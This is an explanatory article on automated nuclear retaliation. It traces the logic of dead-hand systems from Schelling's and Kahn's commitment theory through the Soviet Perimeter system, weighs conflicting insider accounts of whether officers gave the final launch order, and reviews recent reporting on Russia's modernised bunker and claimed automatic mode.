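# Automated nuclear retaliation, from the Soviet Perimeter system to AI in nuclear command

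## Why would a state let a machine order nuclear retaliation?

Automated nuclear retaliation is the use of a machine to order a nuclear strike in reply to an attack, with little or no human decision at the moment of launch. It is meant to guarantee a reply even if the attack has killed the people who would normally order one. A system that can deliver a launch order after the leadership's death is usually called a dead hand, which is also the Western nickname for Perimeter, a Soviet system from the Cold War. According to Engadget's *The Soviets once tasked an AI with our mutually assured destruction*, Perimeter left the decision to an officer in a bunker if its links to the General Staff had gone dead. An American proposal in 2019 was to build a counterpart to Perimeter based on artificial intelligence. In November 2024 the United States and China both declared that humans should keep control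 of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

Letting a machine order nuclear retaliation addresses a real problem in how nuclear states detect attacks and pass on orders, though it may still be reckless.

### Detecting, deciding and directing

Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, is the people, sensors, links and procedures a state uses to detect an attack, decide whether to use nuclear weapons and send orders to its forces. The American version is the best documented. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025), a briefing for members of Congress, cites an estimate of 250 systems on the ground, in the air and in space. These systems must keep working during and after an attack.

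Detection begins with infrared satellites, which pick up the heat of a rocket engine within minutes of liftoff. Ground radars then detect the missiles in flight. In a timeline written for the disarmament group Global Zero (2020), the former missile launch officer Bruce Blair puts radar detection at 10 to 15 minutes after launch. American practice calls for both kinds of sensor to confirm an attack, a rule known as dual phenomenology. The two are independent and work on different physical principles, so a fault that affects one is unlikely to affect the other. Existing warning systems already detect and track launches semi-automatically, and human operators interpret the result (Agahi 2026, *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*).

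If officers at the warning centres are confident enough in what they see, they bring in increasingly senior people until the president joins an emergency conference. Only the president can order nuclear use, and he needs nobody's consent. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) describes the next steps. The president picks from a book of prepared strike options, or asks for something else if time allows, and proves his identity with a code on a plastic card. The Pentagon's command centre turns the choice into an encrypted message of about 150 characters, which could go out within a minute. Crews could launch land-based missiles about two minutes after receiving the message, submarines need about 15 minutes, and nobody can recall a missile after launch.

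Missiles from Russian territory would take around 30 minutes to reach the United States, according to a Congressional Research Service primer on launch authority, and missiles from submarines close to the coast might take half as long. Suppose radars confirm an attack 10 to 15 minutes after a launch from Russia, and sending the order and firing the land-based missiles takes another three. That leaves 12 to 17 minutes for everything else, including the officers' assessment, finding the president and the briefing. Some analysts estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to take in the information and decide. A submarine-launched missile would leave even less time, because encoding the order and turning the keys would take just as long. These are all analysts' estimates, and the steps could take longer in a real crisis.

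### The decapitation problem

The prospect of a second strike, which is retaliation by forces that survived the first, is supposed to deter an enemy from attacking. The United States keeps missiles in silos and on submarines, and bombs on aircraft, partly so that no single attack can destroy them all. But surviving weapons are useless without an order to launch, and very few people can give one. A decapitation strike tries to kill those people or cut them off from their forces, using missiles that may arrive in 15 minutes. If it succeeds, the attacker can prevent retaliation without having to find every submarine at sea.

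Deterrence depends on what the attacker believes, so it fails if an attacker is convinced that killing a few people would prevent retaliation. Even if the attacker is wrong, retaliating does little to help a victim that has already been struck.

One remedy is to make the launch order easier to give, but that conflicts with the state's aim of preventing unauthorised or accidental use. Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, describe what specialists call the always/never requirement. The forces must always be able to carry out a presidential order, under any conditions, and must never launch or detonate a weapon without one, or by accident. War on the Rocks, a defence journal, calls the procedures that enable release on a proper order positive control, and the features that otherwise inhibit use negative control. The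 political scientist Whitlark (2019), in *Should Presidential Command Over Nuclear Launch Have Limitations?*, adds that both the owner and the adversary have to believe that the arsenal meets the requirement. If they doubt it, the adversary may be tempted to strike first.

Measures that make retaliation more reliable tend to make it harder to prevent a launch that shouldn't happen, and vice versa, because both goals depend on the same locks, sensors and people. American submarine crews kept some technical ability to fire without contact with the national command until 1997, when the Pentagon finished fitting coded control devices to the missiles. This made a rogue launch much harder, but each submarine came to depend on a message that could not be sent if the president was dead. For land-based missiles, the designers gave more weight to reliable retaliation. Knight-Boyle explains that five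 crews of two officers control each squadron of 50 missiles, and that the votes of two crews are enough to launch. The missiles can therefore be launched even if three crews refuse or are killed, but fewer people are needed to carry out an order that should not have been given.

Warning involves the same trade-off. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, studied a redacted instruction from Strategic Command, the headquarters responsible for American nuclear forces, and found that its doctrine for regional attacks accepts possible false warnings in exchange for more time to raise the alert. The trade-off doesn't always hold, since a sturdier radio link helps with both demands. But once such improvements run out, a government has to choose which kind of failure it fears more.

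### Four answers to decapitation

Governments and strategists have devised four main ways to ensure nuclear retaliation. They differ in who or what makes the decision, and on what basis.

| Answer | Who or what decides | On what evidence | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch on warning | The national leader | Satellite and radar data on incoming missiles | Before any warhead explodes |
| Ride-out | The leader or a surviving successor | Actual explosions and damage | After the attack, with no fixed deadline |
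| Predelegation | A military commander, under instructions given in advance | What the commander can observe, often including loss of contact with the leader | During or after the attack |
| Automation | A machine applying conditions that leaders approved in advance | Sensor readings and the state of the command links | Once the conditions are met |

Under launch on warning, the leader orders retaliation before a decapitating strike can kill them or cut their communications, but must decide on sensor data alone. The Congressional Research Service reports critics' argument that the United States received several false warnings during the Cold War, and that a president who had acted on one of them within the half hour would have started a global nuclear war. Defenders of the option answer that a president is free to wait, and that advisers would be unlikely to read ambiguous data as an all-out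 attack. That answer seems right in calm periods but is less reassuring during a crisis, when an attack looks plausible and waiting looks most dangerous.

A state that waits until an attack has hit before retaliating has the best possible evidence that the attack is real, because the bombs have already gone off. But it needs weapons and command posts that survive. The United States relies on submarines for much of this, and on aircraft that can take over from command centres on the ground. One of them, the E-6B, can relay a launch order to submarines and can launch land-based missiles whose control centres are out of action. The Congressional Budget Office put the cost of sustaining and modernising American nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) as a whole at $154 billion for 2025 to 2034. Even with these systems, somebody with the authority to give the order still has to be alive,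 know that the authority is now theirs, and be able to reach the forces.

Predelegation deals with that gap by giving authority to lower commanders ahead of time. American presidents turned to it in the 1950s, when early warning hardly existed and orders travelled slowly. Instructions that Dwight Eisenhower approved in 1959 allowed certain commanders to authorise nuclear use in response to a major attack if they could not reach the president in time or at all. In January 1961 McGeorge Bundy, John F. Kennedy's national security adviser, warned Kennedy that if Soviet forces made a major move while the White House was out of contact, an officer lower down might "start the thermonuclear holocaust" without asking anyone. The United States later withdrew these authorities step by step. General C. Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that officials had gradually recognised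 that "the risks outweighed the benefits". Better warning and communications also made the authorities less necessary.

Automation is closer to predelegation than to launch on warning. Under both automation and predelegation, the leader makes the real decision in peacetime by setting the conditions for retaliation, which a person or machine applies later. A commander with standing orders can hesitate, try the telephone again, or notice that the facts do not fit, while a machine can only apply the conditions as its designers wrote them. How much this difference matters depends on the design. In an automated mode, the machine gathers the evidence and makes a launch possible, but a person still gives the final order. In an automatic mode, the machine issues the order once the conditions are met.

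An automated system that waits for nuclear explosions on home soil and for silence from the leadership has more evidence of an attack than a president looking at radar tracks. Such a system might also make launch on warning less tempting, because leaders who trust that retaliation will come in any case can wait out a doubtful warning. But the "never" half of the requirement then depends on the sensors, the software and the foresight of whoever set the conditions for launch, and in the automatic mode nobody is left to catch a mistake in any of them.

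### Commitment and the doomsday machine

Decapitation leaves a state unable to retaliate even if it wants to. Strategists in the 1950s also worried that a state able to retaliate might choose not to. Retaliation does not bring back a destroyed city, so a leader whose country is in ruins might see no point in killing millions more people, and an attacker could count on that.

The general theory comes from the economist Thomas Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), which considers threats that the threatener would have no reason to carry out once they had failed. Such a threat is believable only if the threatener has given up the choice. In Schelling's simplest case, a man is buying a house that is worth $20,000 to him. If he makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000, the seller can no longer hope to push him higher. In an example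 closer to nuclear weapons, someone who visibly carries explosives that must blow up both people in any assault may deter an attacker better than someone who keeps control over the explosives. Schelling writes that, for the greatest credibility, a threat should "leave as little room as possible for judgment or discretion", and a machine that retaliates by itself leaves none.

How much of this applies to a dead hand is debatable. Doubt that a state would carry out its threat is strongest when it threatens nuclear war over a small provocation, which is the case Schelling had in mind when he mentioned massive retaliation. The doubt is weaker after an all-out attack, because few attackers would risk their country on the hope that the survivors would choose not to retaliate. So the better argument for automating a second strike is that the state might be unable to order one. Schelling also saw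 how commitment can go wrong. If two bargainers commit themselves by letter to incompatible positions before either letter arrives, both are stuck. And when a threat has failed to deter, both sides have an interest in undoing it, which an automatic system makes impossible.

Herman Kahn took this logic to its extreme in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). Kahn was a nuclear strategist at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advised the US Air Force. In a passage that Air Force Magazine reprinted as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014), he imagines a device, costing perhaps $10 billion, built only to destroy all human life. It sits deep underground, connected to a computer and to hundreds of sensors across the United States, and goes off if, say, five nuclear bombs explode over the country. Kahn writes that, coding errors aside, this would seem the ideal deterrent to a direct attack.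 According to a Hudson Institute paper, he wanted a deterrent to be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, not prone to accidents, and controllable, and the doomsday machine does very well on the first four.

Kahn brought up the machine in order to reject it. His main objection is that deterrence might fail, and a failure "kills too many people and kills them too automatically", with no chance for a human to intervene. Removing the computer would not solve the problem, because no government would want to spend billions to give a few individuals that power over everyone else. Building the machine would also be a provocation, which some would see as worse than an attack. Kahn considers a version that would punish the Soviet Union for breaking a published list of rules, and points out that the Soviets would rush to build their own. The first paragraph of each list would probably forbid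 the other side's machine, leaving both sides committed to incompatible threats, as in Schelling's example of the crossed letters, but with the world at stake.

A dead hand attached to an ordinary arsenal does not aim to kill everybody, so it is not a doomsday machine in this sense. It is closer to what Kahn called a Homicide Pact Machine, which automatically destroys both sides if deterrence fails. Kahn thought this had many of the same drawbacks as a doomsday machine in a less extreme form, but was more dangerous in one respect because some people had stopped finding it bizarre.

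These arrangements can deter only if the other side knows about them. Schelling calls commitments in general a needless loss of flexibility unless the opponent can see and understand them. Daniel Ellsberg, a former colleague of Kahn's at RAND, gives an example from Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964) in a book excerpt published by the Chicago broadcaster WTTW. The film's Soviet leader had installed the machine but not yet told the world about it when a rogue American bomber threatened to set it off. Ellsberg saw a real counterpart in American predelegation, which presidents kept secret. According to an Independent Institute article, he called the result the "Strangelove Paradox". A secret system may reassure its owners, but it cannot deter an attacker who has never heard of it and still thinks that killing the president is enough to prevent retaliation.

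Governments may also be reluctant to bind themselves. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, argues that Schelling's theory poorly describes what states do. Reiter holds that war is so costly that leaders prefer to keep a way out, and that they do not try to make their threats more credible by giving computers the power to start a war. The argument is most convincing for promises to fight on behalf of allies, where a bound leader could be forced into a disaster that was still avoidable. After nuclear explosions at home and the death of the leadership, there is much less freedom of action left to protect. Reiter accepts that states do sometimes bind themselves in narrow circumstances, but no more than they must. The Soviet officer in the bunker, if the accounts of him are right, would fit that description fairly well.

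## How did the Soviet Perimeter system work?

Perimeter was a backup channel for sending launch orders to Soviet nuclear missiles after an attack had killed the leadership or destroyed the ordinary lines of communication. It relied on command missiles, which carry a radio transmitter instead of a warhead and broadcast launch orders as they fly. Former insiders largely agree about this equipment but disagree about whether a person had to decide to launch the command missiles. Most of the public evidence comes from a few Soviet officers and engineers who talked to Americans around and after the end of the Cold War.

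### Fear of decapitation

David Hoffman, a former Moscow bureau chief of the *Washington Post* and author of *The Dead Hand*, a history of the arms race, told Daily Kos (2009) that Soviet leaders began to fear decapitation in the late 1970s. American policy gave them reason to. In 1980 President Jimmy Carter signed a secret directive, PD-59, that made the Soviet political leadership a target of American nuclear weapons. According to Hoffman, Pentagon officials leaked that part so that Moscow would know. The United States was also preparing to put Pershing II missiles in West Germany, and the Kremlin feared that these could reach Moscow in six to ten minutes.

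Hines, Mishulovich and Shull interviewed former Soviet officials for the Pentagon study *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* and heard much the same. General Andrian Danilevich, who served from 1964 to 1990 on the General Staff, the highest Soviet military body, said the Pershings could reach vital regions in six minutes. Soviet missiles needed 32 to 35 minutes to reach American targets. Vitaly Katayev, who worked on defence matters for the Communist Party's Central Committee, said the Pershings could not reach most Soviet missiles, so their only possible target was the leadership in Moscow. His department regarded the early 1980s as a "pre-wartime period" and kept somebody on duty every night. Danilevich also remembered great tension, but said nobody on the General Staff had believed an attack was imminent.

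The Pershing missiles explain Perimeter's urgency better than its origin, since they arrived in December 1983 and Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, dates the system's invention to the 1970s. An older reason was the Soviet plan for using its missiles. Podvig (2026), in *Is the Dead Hand back?*, holds that from the early 1970s the Soviet Union planned mainly to retaliate after riding out an attack, which works only if somebody survives to give the order. The Soviet Union therefore built reserve command posts and many parallel communication channels, including Perimeter.

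Some people who served in or equipped the missile forces described the doctrine differently. General Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Strategic Rocket Forces, said that his service had prepared only to launch on warning, and that an order could travel from Moscow to every launch site in 13 seconds. Viktor Surikov, a former deputy director of a missile research institute, told Hines and colleagues that the best-informed leaders preferred to strike first because they did not trust Soviet communications and missiles to work after an attack.

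These men's accounts of the doctrine conflict, but Perimeter makes sense under any of them. A force that expected to ride out an attack would have needed something like it, and one that meant to launch on warning needed a backup in case the warning came too late or the leader died before deciding. Surikov's distrust of the ordinary links was also a good reason to build an extra one.

According to Blair, the Soviet Union held a full trial of the system on 13 November 1984. American intelligence tracked two long-range Soviet missiles that took off 40 minutes apart, in what looked like a routine test. The first missile had carried the order to launch the second. Perimeter is usually said to have entered service in January 1985.

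### From warning to launch

*The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a reference book that Podvig edited, gives the fullest description of the sequence. The chapter relies mainly on a book by Blair, with additions from Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet colonel who had worked on Perimeter. It therefore gives limited independent support to what either of them said elsewhere.

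Satellites would give the first warning of an attack, and radars would then confirm it, about 14 minutes before the first impact according to Korobushin. The warning centre would send a "missile attack" signal to the General Staff. In a surprise attack, the signal would also activate a direct link between the Soviet leader, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. Nobody could send a launch order without this signal. To strike first, the leader and the defence minister would have had to order officers at the central command post to create the signal by hand. This requirement was meant to prevent the leader from starting a nuclear war alone.

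The leader could then issue the preliminary command, which connected the links of the command system so that a launch order could pass through them. It did not launch any missiles itself. Blair describes an activating message that also contained part of the unlock codes, which the General Staff otherwise withheld so that lower commanders could not launch on their own. Podvig writes that the leader would normally issue the command only after the warning system had detected an attack, but could do so earlier in a crisis.

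The command centre of the Rocket Forces sent out a preliminary command by mistake at least once, according to Yarynich's book, as retold by Podvig. One missile division followed the procedures and raised its readiness, while the others recognised the error.

After a preliminary command, the command posts waited for a launch order from the leader. They could issue one themselves only under three conditions:

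- their equipment confirmed that they had lost contact with the leader;
- sensors registered nuclear explosions on Soviet territory;
- the leader had given permission in advance for this kind of retaliation, most likely together with the preliminary command.

Hoffman describes nearly the same conditions as a checklist for the officers on duty, who had to confirm that the system was on, that the lines to the Kremlin and the commanders were dead, and that there was seismic and other evidence of nuclear strikes.

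Each condition partly guards against false signals from the others. An earthquake can trigger a seismic sensor but gives off no radiation, and a broken cable triggers neither seismic nor radiation sensors. *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (Thompson, 2009), a *Wired* article that draws heavily on Yarynich, also describes a timer. If the sensors detected an explosion but a line to the General Staff still worked, Perimeter waited, probably for 15 minutes to an hour. If no further signs of attack appeared, it shut down, because somebody who could order retaliation was presumably still alive. These precautions would have stopped most accidents. They might not have stopped retaliation if one or two warheads had happened to hit the leadership in Moscow, because the sensor readings and dead lines would have looked much the same as in an all-out attack.

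Once the conditions were met, the power to launch passed to a few officers in a protected post. Hoffman describes three or four of them in a concrete globe deep underground, near a small town outside Moscow. *The Dead Hand by David E Hoffman*, the Independent's review of his book, quotes him calling them "relatively junior duty officers". Thompson thinks a senior minister might also have been there, if the leadership had sent one during the crisis. The post had its own authorising codes, so the officers needed nothing more from the dead leadership.

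On their order, the command missiles would lift off and fly over the missile fields, broadcasting the launch order and the codes for 20 to 50 minutes. The first command missiles were converted from missiles known in the West as the SS-17 and SS-20. Surviving missiles in silos would receive the broadcast and launch without any action by their crews. Submarines and bombers could probably receive the order as well, directly or through relay stations. Blair writes that even missiles on trucks would have launched automatically, whereas Podvig says only that later versions of Perimeter could deliver the order to mobile regiments.

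The November 1984 test went through most of these steps. The General Staff activated the system from a simulated war room in Leningrad. A radio station in the Moscow military district sent a launch order to an SS-20 command missile at the Kapustin Yar test site, which took off and flew within radio range of Kazakhstan. An SS-18 there received the order, left its silo and flew to a test area on the Kamchatka peninsula. The test is good evidence that a broadcast order could launch a missile, bypassing its crew, but much weaker evidence about who would have decided to send that order in a war.

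Much of the confusion about Perimeter comes from mixing up how a launch order was carried out with how it was given. Hardly anyone disputes that the missiles would launch automatically, without action by their crews, when they received a broadcast order. But a person may still have had to decide to send that order.

### Did a person have to give the order?

Blair called Perimeter a doomsday machine in the *New York Times* in October 1993. He wrote that a small team had to be present for "certain mechanical procedures" and that the rest was "totally automated". Electronic devices would detect the break in communications and the nearby explosions, assemble a launch order with codes, and transmit it to the command missiles. Blair had interviewed Russians who designed and operated the system, and American officials had corroborated key details. But it isn't clear from his description whether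 the team could have stopped a launch. They could have if one of their procedures was to turn a key that released the order.

Yarynich, who had spent 30 years in the Strategic Rocket Forces and the General Staff, worked on Perimeter in 1984, when it was nearly finished. He told Thompson that Soviet engineers had designed several systems before 1985 that could retaliate without any human involvement, but that the high command had rejected them all. In the system it accepted, he said, the people in the bunker "can—I would like to underline can—launch".

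The Pentagon's interviews contradict each other on whether the Soviet Union built a fully automatic trigger. In December 1992 Korobushin said that a system called Dead Hand was in place. He said the leadership would switch it on only in a crisis, and a combination of light, radioactivity and pressure would then set off the command missiles without anyone pushing a button. Nine months later Surikov said that he and his subordinates had designed such a trigger, and that the director of his institute and the party secretary responsible for the military industry had approved it. But according to Surikov, it was never built because Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, who became chief of the General Staff in September 1984, rejected it on Korobushin's advice.

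Surikov seems the more reliable of the two. He had little to gain from reporting that the high command had rejected his own design, and a decision in late 1984 fits the date the system entered service. It is unclear why Korobushin would describe a device he had advised against as working. He may have confused the command missiles, which existed, with the trigger, which did not. He may also have wanted an American visitor to believe in the device, since he brought it up to argue that American plans to target the Soviet leadership would have been futile. Both records come from handwritten or remembered notes rather than tapes, so the note-taker may also have made a mistake.

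In a taped interview, Danilevich gave something like both versions. He first described a missile that would take off once seismic activity had confirmed a massive hit, and would signal the remaining weapons to launch. When the interviewer pressed him about systems that would guarantee retaliation even if the leaders were dead, he said that the idea had existed but had got no further, and that it was very dangerous because it could cause an accidental nuclear war. A little later he listed "automatic missiles" among the ways of sending a launch order. His answers are consistent if the automatic missiles relayed launch orders by radio and the rejected idea was a system that could trigger retaliation without human involvement.

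The reference chapter describes another automatic design, based on a countdown. The leader would activate Perimeter at the first signs of an attack, and if no order to stop arrived within a certain time, the command missiles would launch automatically. This would have guaranteed retaliation after a decapitation strike and still left time to cancel if the warning was false. The planners abandoned the design because of the chance that nobody would be able to stop the countdown.

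Hoffman reached the same conclusion as Yarynich. He told Daily Kos that the Soviets had drawn up plans for complete automation but found it too risky to leave the decision to computers, so they put officers in the bunker as a "human firewall". According to the Wilson Center's *Book Discussion*, much of Hoffman's book came from the papers of Katayev, who kept detailed notebooks on the arms race. But the insider Hoffman singled out on Perimeter in the interview was Yarynich, who was also Thompson's main witness and one of the sources for the reference chapter. The agreement between these accounts is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. Katayev was present when Korobushin said that nobody had to push a button, and the record, which is only a summary, includes no objection from him.

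The best evidence is an internal memorandum on making the strategic forces more effective, written in 1985 by Oleg Belyakov, the head of the Central Committee's department for the military industry. Belyakov complained that not enough attention was going to a proposal he considered of great military and political importance, which was to create "a fully automated retaliatory strike system" that the top command would activate in a crisis. He added in parentheses that the adversary should be notified. Podvig posted a copy of the memorandum, with a translated passage, on the website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces in 2006.

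Belyakov was in a position to know what the Soviet Union had built, and he is unlikely to have asked for a system that already existed. Since Perimeter entered service at about the same time, the memorandum is strong evidence that it was not fully automatic. It also supports the general account given by Yarynich, Surikov and Danilevich, that engineers and officials took the idea of a fully automatic system seriously but the military leadership did not adopt it. However, the idea still had a powerful supporter in 1985, and the memorandum can't show what happened after that year.

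Podvig's account has shifted a little. In 2006 he wrote that the Soviet Union never built the automatic system, and told a reader that Perimeter had no automatic response. In 2026 he wrote that the Soviet military had been able to operate the system in automatic mode in the 1980s but did not do so. The difference matters because, on the later account, the high command could have removed the officers from the process without building a new system. No witness settles whether the necessary equipment was there. Still, the evidence fairly strongly favours the view that Perimeter went into service in an automated mode, with officers giving the final order.

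Those officers may have been a weak safeguard. Thompson pointed out to Yarynich that the person in the bunker would be a soldier trained to follow checklists, cut off from the world and facing every sign that an enemy had destroyed his country. When asked what he would do in that position, Yarynich said he could not say whether he would push the button.

### Was Perimeter built to restrain Soviet leaders?

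Yarynich also claimed that Perimeter was meant to stop the Soviet Union from launching too early. Alexander Zheleznyakov, a former Soviet space official, likewise told Thompson that the system was supposed to "cool down all these hotheads and extremists".

The argument for Perimeter is that a leader who is sure of retaliation can wait to see whether a doubtful warning is real. He could switch the system on instead of launching missiles in response to what might be a flock of geese or a faulty radar. If the warning was false, no bombs would explode and the system would stand down. If it was real, the officers in the bunker could retaliate after his death.

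Some of the evidence supports this. In the design that the reference chapter describes, the leader could activate Perimeter before anyone had confirmed an attack, and the early countdown version explicitly allowed cancellation after a false signal. Danilevich said that the warning systems had many times given signals that could have been read as a nuclear attack, so the General Staff saw launching within minutes of detection as problematic. Hoffman also describes Perimeter as a way for the leader to pass the decision to somebody else instead of making it in six or ten minutes.

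All this shows that Perimeter could have had a restraining effect, but not that the Soviet Union built it for that purpose. The only direct evidence of that purpose is what Yarynich and Zheleznyakov said some 25 years later. Yarynich was proud of the system, and people who have worked on such a weapon have an obvious reason to remember it as a safety device. Korobushin, Danilevich and Surikov all discussed automatic retaliation with Hines, and none of them mentioned restraint. Belyakov didn't mention it either in the passage that Podvig translated, where notifying the adversary was presumably meant to deter it.

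Perimeter would also have restrained only a leader who trusted it. Launching on warning saves missiles that would otherwise be destroyed in their silos, and Perimeter could not prevent those losses. Danilevich said that a tenth of the arsenal would have been enough to cause unacceptable damage, and a leader who believed this could have accepted the losses and waited. But if Surikov was right that the best-informed people doubted whether Soviet forces could respond at all after an attack, they would still have been tempted to launch early. Perimeter did not replace the option of launching on warning, which Korobushin said the Soviet Union had spent billions of rubles to perfect.

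Switching Perimeter on would probably have gone together with the preliminary command and a higher state of readiness. According to the reference chapter, an adversary can take such a step as a sign that the other side is willing to use its weapons. A leader who activated Perimeter to gain time in a crisis might have alarmed the Americans just when he wanted to find out whether they were attacking. So although Perimeter could plausibly have given leaders more time, that is a weak explanation of why it was built.

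### Why keep a deterrent secret?

The Soviet Union told the United States nothing about Perimeter. George Shultz, the American secretary of state for most of the 1980s, told Thompson that he had never heard of it. Neither had Yuli Kvitsinsky, the lead Soviet arms negotiator when the system was created. By Schelling's reasoning about commitments, this secrecy wasted much of the system's value as a deterrent.

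The Soviets may have kept Perimeter secret partly because they feared sabotage. If the Americans had known about the bunkers and the command missiles, they could have targeted them or looked for ways to disable them. Thompson mentions this fear, and Hoffman thinks it likely, though he admitted he had no proof. The Soviet military's habit of secrecy must also have played a part, since it did not tell even its own negotiators about the system.

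Thompson's main explanation for the secrecy is that the system was built to calm Soviet leaders, so the Americans did not need to know about it. In a radio interview carried by KPBS, the host Guy Raz doubted this, pointing out that the United States had publicised its planned missile defences as a deterrent. Thompson replied that the Soviets thought very differently about deterrence. Raz's doubt was reasonable, because publicity would not have made the system less reassuring to Soviet leaders. Even if Thompson is right about the system's purpose, that only explains why secrecy did less harm than it seems to have done. The fear of sabotage is a better explanation for why the Soviet Union gave up the additional deterrence.

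The Soviet Union hid the equipment that would have made retaliation after a decapitation strike more certain, but it publicly threatened to retaliate. Danilevich said that officials from the defence minister down repeatedly declared that even a single American nuclear weapon would bring a full nuclear response, because they wanted Washington to believe that retaliation was inevitable. He also said that this was propaganda, and that the leaders would in fact have met to discuss what to do.

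Belyakov wanted to tell the adversary about the fully automatic system, so at least one senior official saw the problem with secrecy at the time. Yarynich, who had visited the bunkers in the early 1980s, called it "utter stupidity" to keep the system secret, according to a tribute in West Hawaii Today (2012). When Blair wrote about Perimeter in the *New York Times*, the Soviet Union had been gone for almost two years, and the system belonged to Russia.

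## Can Russia's system now launch without a human decision?

Russia's system can probably launch without a human decision, but only once the leadership has switched it to an automatic mode. Nearly all the public evidence for such a mode comes from Viktor Khalin, a retired major general who led a modernisation of Perimeter. He has written that Russia can retaliate in either an automated or an automatic mode. His claim reached a wide audience in September 2026, when three news organisations published an investigation into a command bunker in the Ural Mountains. Many of the reports that followed said Russia was reviving Perimeter, although it had almost certainly remained in service.

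### Signs of life after 1991

Russian officials said little about Perimeter after inheriting it. Peck writes in *This Might Be Russia's Scariest Doomsday Weapon* of "cryptic clues" over the years that it still existed, though some were fairly plain. In 2011 Sergei Karakaev, the serving commander of the Strategic Rocket Forces, told the newspaper Komsomolskaya Pravda that Perimeter existed and was on combat duty, meaning manned and ready for use. In 2018 Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of the same force, told a Russian military weekly that the system still worked and that engineers had improved it. He was less sure how much it would achieve, since it could launch only the missiles that had survived a first strike. Both men had an interest in making the deterrent sound effective, but Karakaev was at least in a position to know whether the system was in service.

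Russia also kept developing command missiles. *Could a machine give Russia's nuclear launch order?* (Khodorkovsky, 2026) lists the successive types. Khodorkovsky, an exiled businessman, founded the Dossier Center, one of the three organisations behind the investigation, so his article is a summary by an interested party. The first command missile sat in a silo. The next two were mobile. Gorn used the Pioneer missile (the SS-20 of the 1984 test), and Sirena used the newer Topol. A third mobile type, Sirena-M, uses the Yars, one of Russia's current long-range missiles, and the military planned to receive it by 2025. A government that had given up on Perimeter would probably not have ordered new missiles for it. But a command missile only carries the launch order, so a new model isn't evidence of whether a person or a machine would give that order.

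The best-known signal was a threat from Dmitry Medvedev, a former president who was then deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council. LADbible's *Russia has 'Doomsday' nuclear war response that will obliterate anything it targets* reports that on 31 July 2025 he told Donald Trump to remember how dangerous the "fabled 'Dead Hand'" could be. The two were quarrelling in public, and Trump had brought forward his deadline for ending the war in Ukraine. Euromaidan Press' *Russia may prepare to launch “flying Chornobyl” again* recounts that Trump then ordered the deployment of two nuclear submarines, but didn't say whether they carried nuclear weapons or were only nuclear-powered.

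Medvedev had no command over the forces and gave no technical details, so his post is poor evidence about the system's condition. But the post, which used the Western nickname "Dead Hand", does show that Russian politicians had stopped trying to hide Perimeter from Americans.

### What the investigators found

*Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* (2026), by the Danish outlet Danwatch, is one of three articles from a joint investigation with The Sunday Times and the Dossier Center. The articles are about Object 1335, a Strategic Rocket Forces command post inside Kosvinsky Kamen, a mountain near the village of Kytlym in the northern Urals.

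During 2024 Danwatch collected more than two million documents from a public database of Russian military procurement. The authorities repeatedly tried to restrict access, but the journalists got around this with scripts and a network of servers in Russia, Kazakhstan and Belarus. Some of the files went back to 2011, according to The Insider's *Times report says Russia reactivated its “Dead Hand” nuclear retaliation system* (2026). The investigators compared the documents with satellite images and photographs posted by Russian military personnel, and interviewed former soldiers from the base.

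The defence ministry began placing thousands of orders for Object 1335 in 2018. Purchases peaked in 2020 and 2021, and the journalists could follow them until August 2024. NV's *Russia upgrades secret Ural bunker tied to ‘Dead Hand’ nuclear command system* (2026) lists at least 22,000 tonnes of steel, 56,500 tonnes of cement and about 600 kilometres of electrical cable. Per Goltermann, a professor at the Technical University of Denmark, estimated that the cement would make around 150,000 cubic metres of concrete. That much concrete needs far more than the 13,000 tonnes of sand and crushed stone ordered, so either the builders used rock dug out of the mountain or many deliveries are missing from the files. Danwatch treats its totals as a minimum.

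The construction files mention at least 24 underground spaces, and the main entrance is about 2.5 kilometres from the emergency exits. One former soldier said people travelled through the tunnels by bus. Satellite images show extensive digging and what look like six new entrances. The ministry also bought filters against radioactive dust and chemical agents, and refrigeration equipment with a capacity of about 5 megawatts, enough to cool many radio transmitters and computers. NV reports that one document describes a site for control and communications systems with permanent quarters for staff on combat duty. So the planners expected people to be there, but the site would need a crew whether or not that crew made the final decision to launch.

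None of this, including the orders for cement and cable, shows how the system authorises a launch or whether an officer has to turn a key. The contractors needed licences from the security service for work involving state secrets, and the most sensitive equipment is unlikely to have gone through a public database. The dates are also a problem, because the new control equipment was apparently ready by 2010, a year before the earliest files and eight years before the large orders began. The investigators documented the rebuilding of a bunker, but for the automation they had to rely on what Russian officers had published.

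Kaduk (2026), in *Putin's "Dead Hand"*, an article for the Ukrainian magazine Focus, reports a suspicion that Moscow deliberately left the documents in the open for Western intelligence services to read. The attempts to restrict access count against this, and a planted story would not explain the heaps of excavated rock in the satellite images. The suspicion is more reasonable for the officers' articles, since planting a few sentences in a newspaper is easy.

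### What Khalin wrote

Khalin helped to create Perimeter in the 1970s. BlackSeaNews' *"Doomsday Bunker" Built for Putin in the Urals in Case of Nuclear War*, which summarises a Moscow Times report, gives his account of its modernisation. According to Khalin, Vladimir Putin signed a secret decree in May 2005 ordering a new control component for the system. Khalin says he led the modernisation from 2005 to 2010, and that by then his team had tested the new system and sent it to the mountain.

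Khalin described the results in *Veteran Missileman*, a newspaper for former members of the missile forces. In 2022, according to The Insider, he wrote that work was under way at Object 1335 to place Perimeter's automation system on experimental combat duty. A Colonel Andreyev wrote in a 2025 article that the facility had gone on combat duty in 2023 after years of trial operation. In 2026 Khalin wrote that the site had the "technical capability to carry out an automatic retaliatory strike". In his most quoted sentence, Khalin wrote that the political and military leadership can now retaliate in both automated and automatic modes.

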